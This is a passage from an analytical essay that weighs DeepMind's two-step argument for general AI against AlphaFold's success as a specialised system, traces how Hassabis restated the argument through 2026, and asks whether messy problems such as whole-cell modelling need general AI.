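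Protein structure easily meets the search criterion. In the lecture, Hassabis put the number of possible shapes for a typical protein at about 10^300, compared with 10^170 positions in Go. But Bouatta and colleagues add that only some of these shapes are physically stable, and that evolution has explored only some of the stable ones. A network can learn the regularities in the shapes that remain.

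The objective is also clear. AlphaFold 2 learns to match structures that experimenters have already measured, rather than to find the lowest free energy, as Anfinsen's work might suggest it should. CASP also scores predictions against measured structures. Hassabis's threshold for success was an average error below 1 Å, at which he said predictions become useful to experimentalists. Bouatta and colleagues call such a well-defined objective unusual in biology.

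AlphaFold came closest to failing for lack of data. It had no good simulator and could not generate its own training data the way AlphaGo had by playing against itself. It had about 170,000 known protein structures to learn from. Hassabis, who put the number at 150,000, told Manyika that this was "just about enough". Bouatta and colleagues doubt that the same approach would transfer easily to RNA and other chain-like molecules.

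All three conditions were in place before DeepMind started on the problem. Biologists had posed the question, CASP had settled how to score the answers, and tens of thousands of experimenters had supplied the examples.

### The case against the two-step argument

AlphaFold, a specialised system, solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structure in 2020, before anyone had built general AI. By Hassabis's definition of AGI, general AI still does not exist, so waiting for it would have delayed this work until at least now. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published over 214 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) cites the Nobel committee's count of more than two million AlphaFold users in 190 countries.

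The problem was also hard. Lupas and colleagues wonder whether it was beyond the human mind, because people are bad at analysing the complex correlations that the network detects. If they are right, a lack of some kind of intelligence was holding the field back, as premise 3 requires. But the missing ability was narrow, and AlphaFold could supply it without being a general system.

AlphaFold does not affect the sufficiency version of the argument. It does not refute the necessity version either, because one counterexample is not enough, but in 2010 protein structure would have looked like a good candidate for a problem that needs general AI, and defenders now have to name others. AlphaFold counts against the efficiency version because the specialised route was clearly faster, though this is only one case and an unusually favourable one. A specialised system should do well on a problem that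 meets all three of Hassabis's criteria, so its success there is weak evidence about messy problems.

### Did it take a general-AI laboratory?

Defenders of the argument can reply that AlphaFold was a by-product of the search for general AI. In his lecture, Hassabis describes games as a critical stepping stone and thanks the teams behind AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. David Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who were lead authors on DeepMind's papers on Go and the video game StarCraft II, also co-wrote Jumper and colleagues' paper. DeepMind also had Google's money and chips.

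The reply is weaker on methods than it first appears. AlphaGo relied on reinforcement learning, but Bouatta and colleagues point out that DeepMind had disclosed no use of it in AlphaFold. Hassabis sees a common pattern in the two systems, in which a learned model guides a search through a huge space. AlQuraishi likewise says that the way AlphaFold 2 constantly refines its own output reminds him of reinforcement learning. But these are resemblances, and some of the most important ideas came from elsewhere. Academic biologists worked out how to use correlated mutations. Two academic groups, one of them AlQuraishi's, had already built networks that could be trained in one piece from sequence to structure, although neither network was competitive.

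Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, so that a program could give more weight to the most relevant words of a sentence at each step. The same mechanism works on proteins, which is good evidence for general *methods* and for paying people to invent them. But translation is itself a specialised task, and AlphaFold 2 used a technique from it without needing a system that could both translate and predict protein structures.

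Staff and money are a stronger part of the reply. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, asked why DeepMind had succeeded rather than a university. He mainly credited the particular people on the team, then how DeepMind organised them. They were experienced professionals with little administrative work and a single shared goal, whereas university groups depend on students and junior researchers who soon move on and need to make their own names. When the full paper came out, he added first-rate software engineering, which he thought universities would find harder to copy than computing power. He had also criticised drug companies for not investing in structure prediction. They had money and an obvious interest in proteins, so their absence suggests that DeepMind's ambitions influenced who took on the problem.

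RoseTTAFold, an academic system, is a partial test of whether anyone outside a leading deep-learning company could reach AlphaFold's accuracy. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) investigated this question in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. They worked at the University of Washington with David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper. DeepMind had outlined its approach at the CASP14 conference but had not yet published the details, so the group tried combinations of the ideas it had heard. Their best network exchanges information among three descriptions of the protein: the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the positions in space.

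On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold did worse than AlphaFold 2 but clearly better than every other method. In a blind test on 69 proteins in May and June 2021, it outperformed all the other participating servers. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, it took about ten minutes on a single graphics card to predict the backbone, after a database search of about an hour and a half. The RoseTTAFold paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper, about seven months after the CASP14 conference.

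So a university group could come close with modest equipment and without any programme to build general AI. But RoseTTAFold cannot show that universities would have solved the problem unaided, because Baek and colleagues started from DeepMind's ideas and knew that it could be solved. AlQuraishi rejects the comparison for this reason. He looks instead at how far academic methods advanced between the 2018 and 2020 rounds, and he credits much of even that advance to the first AlphaFold. He estimates that universities would have needed at least another five or six years. This is one expert's guess, and he had earlier said ten years while a friend said two, but it is a reasonable measure of what DeepMind contributed.

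The public contribution cost far more. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* (2022) puts the cost of reproducing the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) at around $19 billion, and says that neither AlphaFold nor RoseTTAFold would have been possible without them. The US government has supported the PDB since it opened in 1971, and about 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* (2026). None of this spending had anything to do with general AI. If DeepMind's role in AlphaFold is a reason to fund general-AI laboratories, the PDB's role is at least as strong a reason to fund experiments.

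The reply shows that pursuing general AI can produce useful specialised systems along the way, and that it probably produced AlphaFold several years early. But this differs from DeepMind's original argument. It would hold even if nobody ever solved intelligence, and it would apply equally to any other project that gave a talented team money, computers and time. AlQuraishi suggests concerted efforts on DeepMind's model for other pressing problems, perhaps in climate science, and those teams would not need to aim for general AI. To show that specialised successes depend on general-AI laboratories, a defender would have to explain why such teams would fail, and AlphaFold alone gives no reason to think they would.

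### What AlphaFold left unsolved

CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2's output more narrowly, as the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. Most structures there come from crystals, but in a cell many proteins flex between several shapes, and some have regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

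AlphaFold 2 also did not explain how proteins fold. The videos of its intermediate structures show a network revising its answer, though they may look like a chain folding up. Bouatta and colleagues compare the system to a powerful new experimental technique, which finds a protein's shape without explaining how the protein reached it. Lupas and colleagues think objections about understanding are largely semantic, but they agree that much remained outside AlphaFold 2's scope, including how a protein responds to changing conditions, which molecules it binds to and how it reaches its place in the cell.

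AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, narrowed some of these gaps. It predicts how proteins bind in pairs with other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. That matters for drug design, the business of Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs, because chemists want to see a protein with the drug attached. But Hassabis told Manyika that modelling a whole cell would take much more, because a cell involves cascades of interactions among more than two molecules.

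AlQuraishi had sorted the remaining problems in 2020. He thought that predicting complexes of several proteins was now a matter of engineering, perhaps difficult but with a known route to a solution. The folding process was still an open scientific problem, with almost no experimental data to test predictions against and few clear measures of success. Protein function was harder to classify. A program could learn to assign proteins to biologists' official enzyme categories, but he doubted that this would capture what was interesting about function. To do that, researchers would first have to work out what they wanted to predict.

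## How did DeepMind restate the argument after AlphaFold?

In 2010 Hassabis could only promise investors that general AI would help science. AlphaFold gave him a result to cite, though he hasn't always cited it. He has never withdrawn the two steps, but his statements since 2019 vary on what the second step includes and whether it can begin before the first is finished.

### From the tenth year to the Nobel Prize

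In December 2019, a year before AlphaFold 2's success at CASP, Hassabis marked the start of DeepMind's tenth year with *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019). He gave DeepMind's mission as "to unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". This turns the slogan around, making the answers the goal and intelligence the means, and narrows "everything else" to the biggest questions. Hassabis did not use the term AGI.

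DeepMind was already applying its AI by then. Hassabis listed ecological research in the Serengeti, work to raise the value of Google's wind energy, and a system that predicted dangerous deterioration in patients two days earlier than existing tests. DeepMind had also helped users of Google's Play Store find apps. Hassabis counted the first AlphaFold's win at CASP among the past year's advances, along with results in video games, but did not single it out as evidence.

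That changed in November 2021, when Hassabis announced a new Alphabet company for drug discovery. In the announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), he wrote that techniques developed on games were becoming powerful enough for real-world problems, including scientific discovery. He called AlphaFold 2 an "important first proof point" for the claim that AI can build predictive models of complicated biology, a claim that did not involve AGI.

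He also suggested that AI might do for biology what mathematics did for physics, because living things are probably too complex and messy to describe with a few neat equations. By "messy" he meant that a great many parts interact. Such a problem can still have a clear objective, as protein structure did. His suggestion is therefore a reason to try AI on complicated mechanisms with measurable outcomes, but a weaker one where biologists haven't decided what to measure.

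In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff, Hassabis wrote that "AI - and ultimately AGI" could drive one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history. The word "ultimately" puts general AI at the end of a process that brings benefits along the way. He hoped for a world in which AI "helps solve" humanity's biggest challenges, a more modest aim than solving everything. He also promised products that would improve billions of lives, and said the work needed to move faster.

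He was explaining a merger to employees, so his leaving out AlphaFold may not mean much. Google DeepMind has kept almost the same sentence on its website, which still lists Hassabis as chief executive and so probably predates August 2026.

In November 2024, a month after Hassabis's Nobel Prize was announced, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) returned to the argument's original order in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*. They wrote that DeepMind was founded to build AGI responsibly, and that people could then use it to understand the world and help solve society's greatest challenges. They defined AGI as a system that can do *almost* any cognitive task at a human level, a slightly weaker requirement than Hassabis's usual "all".

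Most of their evidence came from specialised systems. Besides AlphaFold, they cited AI that helps control the plasma in a fusion reactor and AI that predicts river floods up to seven days ahead. The flood service had grown from a pilot in Bangladesh to cover more than 80 countries. They also wrote that predicting the structures of 200 million proteins would have taken about a billion years of PhD time, or roughly five years per protein. Nobody would have assigned a student to each protein, so the figure exaggerates how much research AlphaFold replaced. The figure also doesn't help to compare a specialised system with a general one.

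### The statements of 2026

Hassabis and Manyika returned to the subject in their early 2026 interview for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Hassabis said that people should think of AI as a tool for the next decade or so. Human experts would supply the hypotheses, and AI might make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, AI might become more like a collaborator. He called asking the right question the hardest part of science and said AI could not yet do it at the level of a great scientist.

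This fits awkwardly with his forecasts. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June 2026, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, could propose hypotheses as well as people do. Scientists would then stop being the only source of hypotheses in about four years, well short of a decade. They might still choose to set the questions themselves. But if AI remains a tool in the sense of the *Daedalus* interview, it is not yet the machine the two-step argument is about.

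At Stanford, Hassabis also said the second step was "now much broader than just science and medicine", and mentioned productivity. The following month he published an essay on frontier AI, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called a personal manifesto. In it he compared AGI to the discovery of fire or electricity. He estimated that it would have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, and imagined an era of abundance in which resources no longer limit human progress.

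The essay also excludes some questions from step two. Hassabis wrote that even if the technical problems are solved, people will have to work out what economic models would let everyone thrive, what values to live by and where to find purpose. He said that technologists should not settle these questions alone. He evidently doesn't hold the sufficiency version without exceptions, since that would imply that general AI would settle them.

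In September the company launched the DeepMind Institute (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*), which publishes essays on the consequences of AGI, including economic policy and ways to monitor an AI's reasoning. The institute's introduction begins "As we near AGI". According to a disclaimer, the essays present their authors' ideas and not Google's official view, so they are weak evidence of company policy.

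Hassabis had told the Stanford audience that DeepMind might go back to exactly its old mission statement, and in October he used the slogan again. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him from a Wall Street Journal profile: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." A Chinese account of the same interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), also includes the preceding sentence, in which Hassabis describes the ultimate goal as building AI and understanding the mind, then using it to understand science.

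| Statement | General AI | AlphaFold | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019, tenth-year post | "Recreating intelligence" | One advance among several | Answers to the biggest questions |
| November 2021, Isomorphic Labs | No mention of AGI | "First proof point" | Drug discovery |
| April 2023, merger note | "Ultimately AGI" | No mention | Products, industry, science |
| November 2024, essay with Manyika | The founding mission | Main example | Scientific discovery |
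| Early 2026, *Daedalus* interview | Today's systems not yet close | Main example | Health, energy, climate |
| July 2026, frontier AI essay | "A few short years away" | No mention | Science, medicine, growth, abundance |
| Website, undated | "Ultimately" AGI | One breakthrough among many | Science, work, everyday life |

### Does general AI still have to come first?

Premise 5 is that building general AI should come before applying it. Hassabis's later wording allows for more applications along the way, but DeepMind's practice changed much less. The company was already promising health care products in 2016 and started working on protein folding that year, so AlphaFold 2's success can't have led it to apply its AI early.

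Hassabis has since gone further, saying he would have preferred a slower route to general AI. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ‘10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, paraphrases him as telling The Guardian that he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory longer and use it for things such as curing cancer. McDowell's transcript gives a fuller version in Hassabis's own words. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps like CERN, with the best minds criticising each other's ideas and testing every step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers would have used parts of the work to make specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds", and cure diseases.

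This gives up the strict form of premise 5. If specialised systems can cure diseases while AGI is still ten or more years off, the second step can start before the first is finished. Hassabis also accepts that AGI may arrive later if it is developed more carefully. But he does not concede that general AI is unnecessary, or that specialists should have worked without it. In his plan, research on general intelligence comes first and supplies the ideas for the specialised systems. At Stanford, he described AlphaFold as a specialised hybrid that uses many of the ideas behind general-purpose systems. So he keeps a weaker premise, that research on *general methods* should come before applications, and that premise depends on how much AlphaFold drew on DeepMind's general research.

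A rough calculation shows what the slower plan would have had to deliver. Suppose a strict two-step plan takes twenty years to produce general AI, about the time from DeepMind's founding to Hassabis's forecast of 2030. It yields nothing until then and g units of benefit a year afterwards. The slower plan takes thirty years, but specialised systems yield s units a year in the meantime. It loses ten years of g and gains thirty years of s, so it comes out ahead when

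30s > 10g, or s > g/3

On benefits alone, specialised systems would have to do at least a third as much good each year as general AI to justify the delay. Someone who expects little from general AI could easily believe they would, but Hassabis expects it to bring a century of change in a decade, and AlphaFold, though useful, comes nowhere near a third of that. His preference makes sense mainly if the extra ten years would make general AI safer. On the earlier assumption that a catastrophe would destroy a thousand years of benefits, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A smaller reduction would be enough if the specialised systems did much good in the meantime.

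The same Guardian interview contains an objection to the slower plan. Hassabis said that leading laboratories had systems similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of flaws such as hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. He admitted that nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much use people would get out of them. "You can be a bit too close to your own technology," he said. Keeping language models in the laboratory would have delayed the discovery of those uses, some of which are in science. A closed institution might also have kept underrating its own systems for years.

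Hassabis thinks the slower plan is no longer available because of chatbots. In his account, researchers found that AI could learn language from the internet without acting in the world, which made general models a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. The companies then faced what he called a prisoners' dilemma, because a laboratory that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that releases its model without waiting. This explains why DeepMind did not follow his preferred order, but it doesn't show that the order it followed was better for science.

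Shorter AGI forecasts give premise 5 a new defence. When Hassabis thought AGI was decades away, a five-year specialised project would clearly have finished sooner. 澎湃新闻 reported that in October 2026 he put AGI two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in the year. If he is right, a five-year specialised project started now might be obsolete before it ends. A research manager who trusted the forecast completely might prefer to wait, but would lose years of results if it were wrong. Even if it were right, it would still be unclear how soon AGI could take over any particular project. Investors did not wait for AGI before putting $2.1 billion into Isomorphic Labs in May 2026.

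### What AlphaFold is supposed to prove

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Hassabis had pointed to AlphaFold as the proof of concept for the plan, and Manyika introduced AlphaFold in *Daedalus* as the first proof point for Hassabis's vision. The reported number of researchers using it has also grown, from over two million in the 2024 essay to over three million in 2026. Hassabis's case certainly has more evidence behind it now, if the claim is that AI can solve a hard scientific problem.

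The move is much less complete for the two-step argument. Hassabis presented AlphaFold most directly as proof in 2021, when he was founding a drug company, and he did not mention AGI. The case in his July 2026 essay was almost entirely about AGI. That essay did not mention AlphaFold and described most of the benefits in the future tense. The 2024 essay and the *Daedalus* interview do connect AlphaFold to AGI, but they rely on the success of a specialised system as evidence for a general one that does not exist.

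Hassabis said at Stanford that there weren't enough examples like AlphaFold and that there should be twenty. He added that people in AI had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it. He was discussing how to persuade a sceptical public, but scientists have the same reason to want more examples. Twenty AlphaFolds would strengthen the case for AI in science, and for general AI research as a source of tools, but they would still be specialised systems.

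### From science to abundance

DeepMind extended the argument beyond the science and medicine that Hassabis had in mind in 2010 to include products and wealth, though "everything else" had always sounded broader than science, and the 2019 post already included the Play Store. Products became prominent with the merger in 2023. "Radical abundance" appears in Crouse's report of the 2025 interview and again in *Daedalus*, where Hassabis hoped that people would be living in it by 2050.

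The promise of abundance makes the argument more attractive but harder to check. CASP's assessors could compare a predicted protein with a measured one, but there is no agreed test for whether a society has become abundant. A society could also fail to become abundant for reasons unrelated to the quality of its AI. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the benefits must reach all of humanity, not only a few companies or nations, and he asked economists to work out how to do this. Part of the second step therefore depends on governments and voters, who may need something other than more intelligence to carry it out.

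The role of competition in his account has also changed. In 2023 he told staff that they needed to move faster. By July 2026 he was describing an intense commercial and geopolitical race and warning that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He also partly credits competition for the speed of progress, so the warning is not a simple reversal.

The warning also applies to step one, solving intelligence. In 2019 the mission was to understand intelligence as well as recreate it, and Hassabis said at Stanford that solving it would ideally include understanding its nature. By his own account, building has moved ahead of understanding. A company could reach AGI in 2029 without having solved intelligence in this fuller sense, just as an engineer can build a working engine without a theory of heat. That may be enough to cure diseases, but it would leave the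 company poorly placed to judge whether the machine is safe to use.

### The changes of 2026

Three people closely tied to this work changed jobs in the summer of 2026. On 18 June John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, reports that he planned to rest before starting and that he thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the team six months after his PhD, but neither remark explains why he left.

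On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini. Hassabis wrote to staff that he believed AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. His new roles, like his old ones, cover both general AI and a specialised use of it.

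The same day, Nolan reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing. To explain why he was working outside Google, Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company has room for decisions that may not be in its purest financial interest. Discovery Loop's stated aim includes both better AI and better science, with no requirement that either come first.

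### How OpenAI and Anthropic put the argument

The leaders of the two main rival companies make much the same promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. His claim is as broad as "everything else", though he expected the change to be gradual. Kanchwala recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Amodei judges AI by its performance on tasks, whereas Hassabis requires every capability of the mind, so they could disagree about whether a machine had completed the first step, solving intelligence.

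Anthropic also puts more weight on AI that speeds up its own development, which was I. J. Good's reason for building the machine first. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports the company's view that Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. It adds that, in August 2026, people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Hassabis also discussed self-improving systems in his July essay, but as a reason for stronger safeguards.

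## Do messy problems such as modelling a whole cell need general AI?

Few of the problems that Hassabis named at Oxford have the clear objective and ready-made data that AlphaFold had. A defender of the two-step argument can therefore accept that a specialised system solved protein structure, but argue that such systems work only where people have already defined the objective and gathered the data. On this view, general AI is for the messy problems, which make up most of science.

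### The argument from messy problems

Battery engineers want to replace the liquid inside lithium batteries with a solid that conducts lithium ions. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use the search for such a solid to illustrate research without a clean objective. The material must conduct well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes and be practical to manufacture in bulk. No single quantity that a computer can easily calculate covers all three requirements. Software can already propose materials with whatever property its users specify, but the users still have to work out which property is limiting progress in the field.

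When no score defines success, someone has to choose the question, pick something measurable to stand in for the real goal, design the experiments and notice if the stand-in becomes misleading. The last job is the hardest to give to a specialised system, because a program that optimises a fixed score does not check whether the score is right. Suppose a material conducts well in a simulation and badly in the laboratory. A system rewarded for agreement between the two might discard the material, whereas a chemist might suspect that the simulation had ignored the boundaries between crystal grains, and use the failure to improve the simulation. Bisht and colleagues add that the right objective changes as results come in, so nobody could specify it at the start.

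The chemist's suspicion might come from a lecture about a different material, from knowing how a supplier prepares its powders, or from a sense that a curve looks too smooth. If the clue that exposes a bad stand-in can come from almost anywhere, a machine that does the whole job alone needs very broad knowledge and the judgment to use it, which is close to how Hassabis defines general AI.

A measure that stands in for the real goal can mislead on a large scale. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, searched for new crystals using calculated stability as the measure and predicted 2.2 million structures. Bisht and colleagues recount that the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri then assessed its proposals for novelty, practical use and whether they could be made with current technology. The overwhelming majority failed on at least one of these criteria. GNoME had met its clearly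 defined objective, but stability doesn't guarantee that a crystal will be useful.

A convenient score can also affect which problems scientists choose. An analysis of 41.3 million research papers, cited by Bisht and colleagues, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 per cent as AI spread. This association doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, but we would expect it if researchers drift towards problems that have plenty of data and a score to maximise.

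### How good is the judgment of present systems?

General models are the obvious candidates for this work because they have the broadest knowledge of any AI, but Bisht and colleagues argue that they can't yet do it alone in the natural sciences. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find a mistake within seconds. One reason is that models learn from published papers, which omit much of what working scientists know. Papers seldom mention which recipes fail, which reagents vary between suppliers or which materials several groups tried and quietly dropped. In one study of simulated research, language models could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

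A larger study covered more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent of cases. The underlying model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance in success, against 1.5 per cent for the tools, memory and critics built around it. Bisht and colleagues cite this as evidence that improving those additions won't fix the failures. It also gives reason to expect that better models might, and models have been improving quickly.

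They also tested the variety of AI-generated ideas by giving 12 leading models from four companies the text of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asking for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They then estimated how many effectively different ideas each batch contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 different ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figure rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Consulting more models evidently adds little variety. But ten human readers of the same paper might not do much better, because some next steps are far more obvious than others in most papers.

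A defender of the two-step argument can accept all these results and reply that if present models lack judgment, that is a reason to build general AI, which by definition would have it. But for now, people supply that judgment. Bisht and colleagues list AI systems that proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease, wrote scientific reports and generated millions of crystal structures. In each case, people specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success.

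### Can people split the problem up?

The main alternative to general AI is a division of labour in which people set the goals and split the messy problem into parts that each have a well-defined objective, and specialised systems work on the parts. People with tools are already general problem-solvers, so this plan doesn't require building a general AI.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, describe one way to organise such work. They note that existing systems solve important tasks within set limits but "do not decide which question matters". Their own system, BLAZE, also starts with a question from a person, who specifies the scope and resources. AI agents in different roles then search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and criticise the results. If the evidence is too weak, the project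 returns to an earlier stage, and some steps need a person's approval. Yao and colleagues report only three completed analyses and don't claim to have shown that BLAZE makes research better or faster.

Some work that seems to need judgment also becomes an ordinary learning task once somebody records the right data. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds of a particular family. A chemist's feel for what will work may be hard to put into words, but here a specialised system learned something at least as useful from old laboratory records.

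The weak point of dividing the work is combining the parts. Each part can score well while the whole is wrong, and someone has to know how to divide the problem. The cell is a good test of whether people can manage this, because biologists have been modelling its parts separately and combining the models for well over a decade.

### Why a cell is hard to model

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a living cell behaves and responds to changes. *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) describes three obstacles to making one. Cells work on many scales at once, from atoms to tissues. They contain huge numbers of molecules, whose processes affect one another. They also respond non-linearly, which means a small change can have a large effect. For example, changing a single letter of a cell's DNA can make the cell diseased,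 even though it may survive losing a whole gene.

Another difficulty is that measurements of the same organism can disagree between laboratories, and even between days in one laboratory, as Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. Other measurements don't exist at all. The same genetic change can also have different effects in a liver cell and a neuron, or in one cell before and after an infection.

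Whole-cell modelling also lacks a single target. A protein usually has a main shape, so assessors can compare a prediction with it. But a cancer biologist may want to know which mutations will make a cell malignant, a developmental biologist what its descendants will become, and a microbiologist how a virus will change it. Somebody has to decide which behaviours count, and how much, before a model can be scored on whether it behaves like the real cell.

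### Building a cell from its parts

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) built the first whole-cell model by dividing the work almost exactly as the alternative to general AI suggests, though they wrote the parts by hand. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, they modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They sorted the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down proteins, and gave each its own sub-model with whatever mathematics suited it. The sub-models share 16 groups of variables, including the number of each molecule and the shape of the cell. Each one runs alone for a simulated second, the program updates the shared variables, and the cycle repeats thousands of times until the cell divides.

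The team took more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications. The finished model matched the bacterium's doubling time and chemical make-up, which they had used to build it, and several data sets they had not used. They then disabled each gene in the model in turn. The model classed 284 genes as essential to life and 117 as dispensable, and its classifications matched laboratory results 79 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but most genes in so small a genome are essential, so a rule that called every gene essential would also have scored quite well.

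The model also led to a new idea about timing. Simulated cells varied widely in how long they waited before copying their DNA, yet the length of the whole life cycle varied by only about 9 per cent. Nobody had put a rule for this into the model. Cells that started late had built up a larger stock of DNA's building blocks and so copied faster.

Its wrong predictions were at least as useful. The simulation predicted that cells without a gene called *lpdA* would die, but an earlier experiment had found that they live. Karr and colleagues grew the altered bacteria. Their first way of measuring growth detected none, but a second showed that the bacteria were growing, much more slowly than normal. They then searched the genome for another gene that might be doing part of the missing gene's work and found a good candidate. They had no score to guide them, so they treated the wrong prediction as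 a clue and drew on what they knew about enzymes. People supplied the kind of judgment here that is supposed to require general AI.

They called the model a first draft. *M. genitalium* is hard to study, so much of the data came from other organisms. Some data also conflicted. For example, the published figure for the amount of DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome. Georgouli and colleagues describe later work in which the model's errors led researchers to remeasure some enzymes and find that a few published values were wrong by a factor of up to 10,000.

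A later model of the gut bacterium *E. coli* revealed an inconsistency between measurements that had each looked reasonable alone. The model covers 1,214 genes, a little over 40 per cent of the well-understood ones, and has more than 19,000 parameters. When the researchers combined the measurements, the simulated cell's protein-making and gene-reading machinery ran too slowly to produce the growth rate that other experimenters had measured. The model also showed that some essential genes stay inactive for a whole life cycle while the cells keep dividing. A model of baker's yeast includes all 6,447 of its genes but, like the model of *M. genitalium*, relies partly on measurements from other species.

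### The simplest living cell

Other researchers have made the cell itself simpler. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California removed genes from a bacterium until it had little more than it needs to live and divide in the laboratory. The result, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, report that 452 of them code for proteins, and that even in this stripped-down cell the function of 87 of those, about one in five, is unclear.

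The 2022 model has over 7,000 reactions and comes in two versions. The simpler one treats the cell as a well-stirred bag of chemicals and can simulate a whole life cycle. The other gives every large molecule a position in space, but the team could run it for only the first 20 minutes. In the simpler version, cells doubled their surface area in about 98 minutes on average, close to the real cell's doubling time of 105 minutes. But 33 of the 207 simulated cells ran out of a chemical they needed to take up and burn sugar. These cells recovered in the simulation when a gene that the cell's designers had removed was put back, but nobody had yet tried this in living cells. The model left out cell division and nearly all the machinery that switches processes on and off.

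In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues filled several of these gaps by simulating the whole life cycle in three dimensions, including growth, chromosome copying and division into two daughter cells. They made 50 runs, each taking four to six days on two powerful graphics processors (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). The simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one (Yates, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026).

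This is a remarkable result for such a complex simulation, but the timing is only partly a prediction. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the simulation in light of experiments and used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows. The simulation also averages over molecular motion instead of following individual atoms. ScienceBlog adds that it leaves out polysomes, clusters of ribosomes that work on the same genetic message, so the simulated cell makes slightly too little of some proteins. The simulation also pushes the two daughter chromosomes apart partly with an artificial force, because nobody knows how this bacterium separates them.

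The artificial force marks a gap that more computing power would not close. Someone has to propose a mechanism and an experiment to test it. A biologist can do that, though a general AI might do it sooner.

The simulation is also slow. It takes six days, about 80 times as long as the living cell. A human cell has roughly 40 times as many genes and is far larger. For most uses in medicine, researchers need a method that doesn't simulate the chemistry step by step.

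### Learning a cell from data

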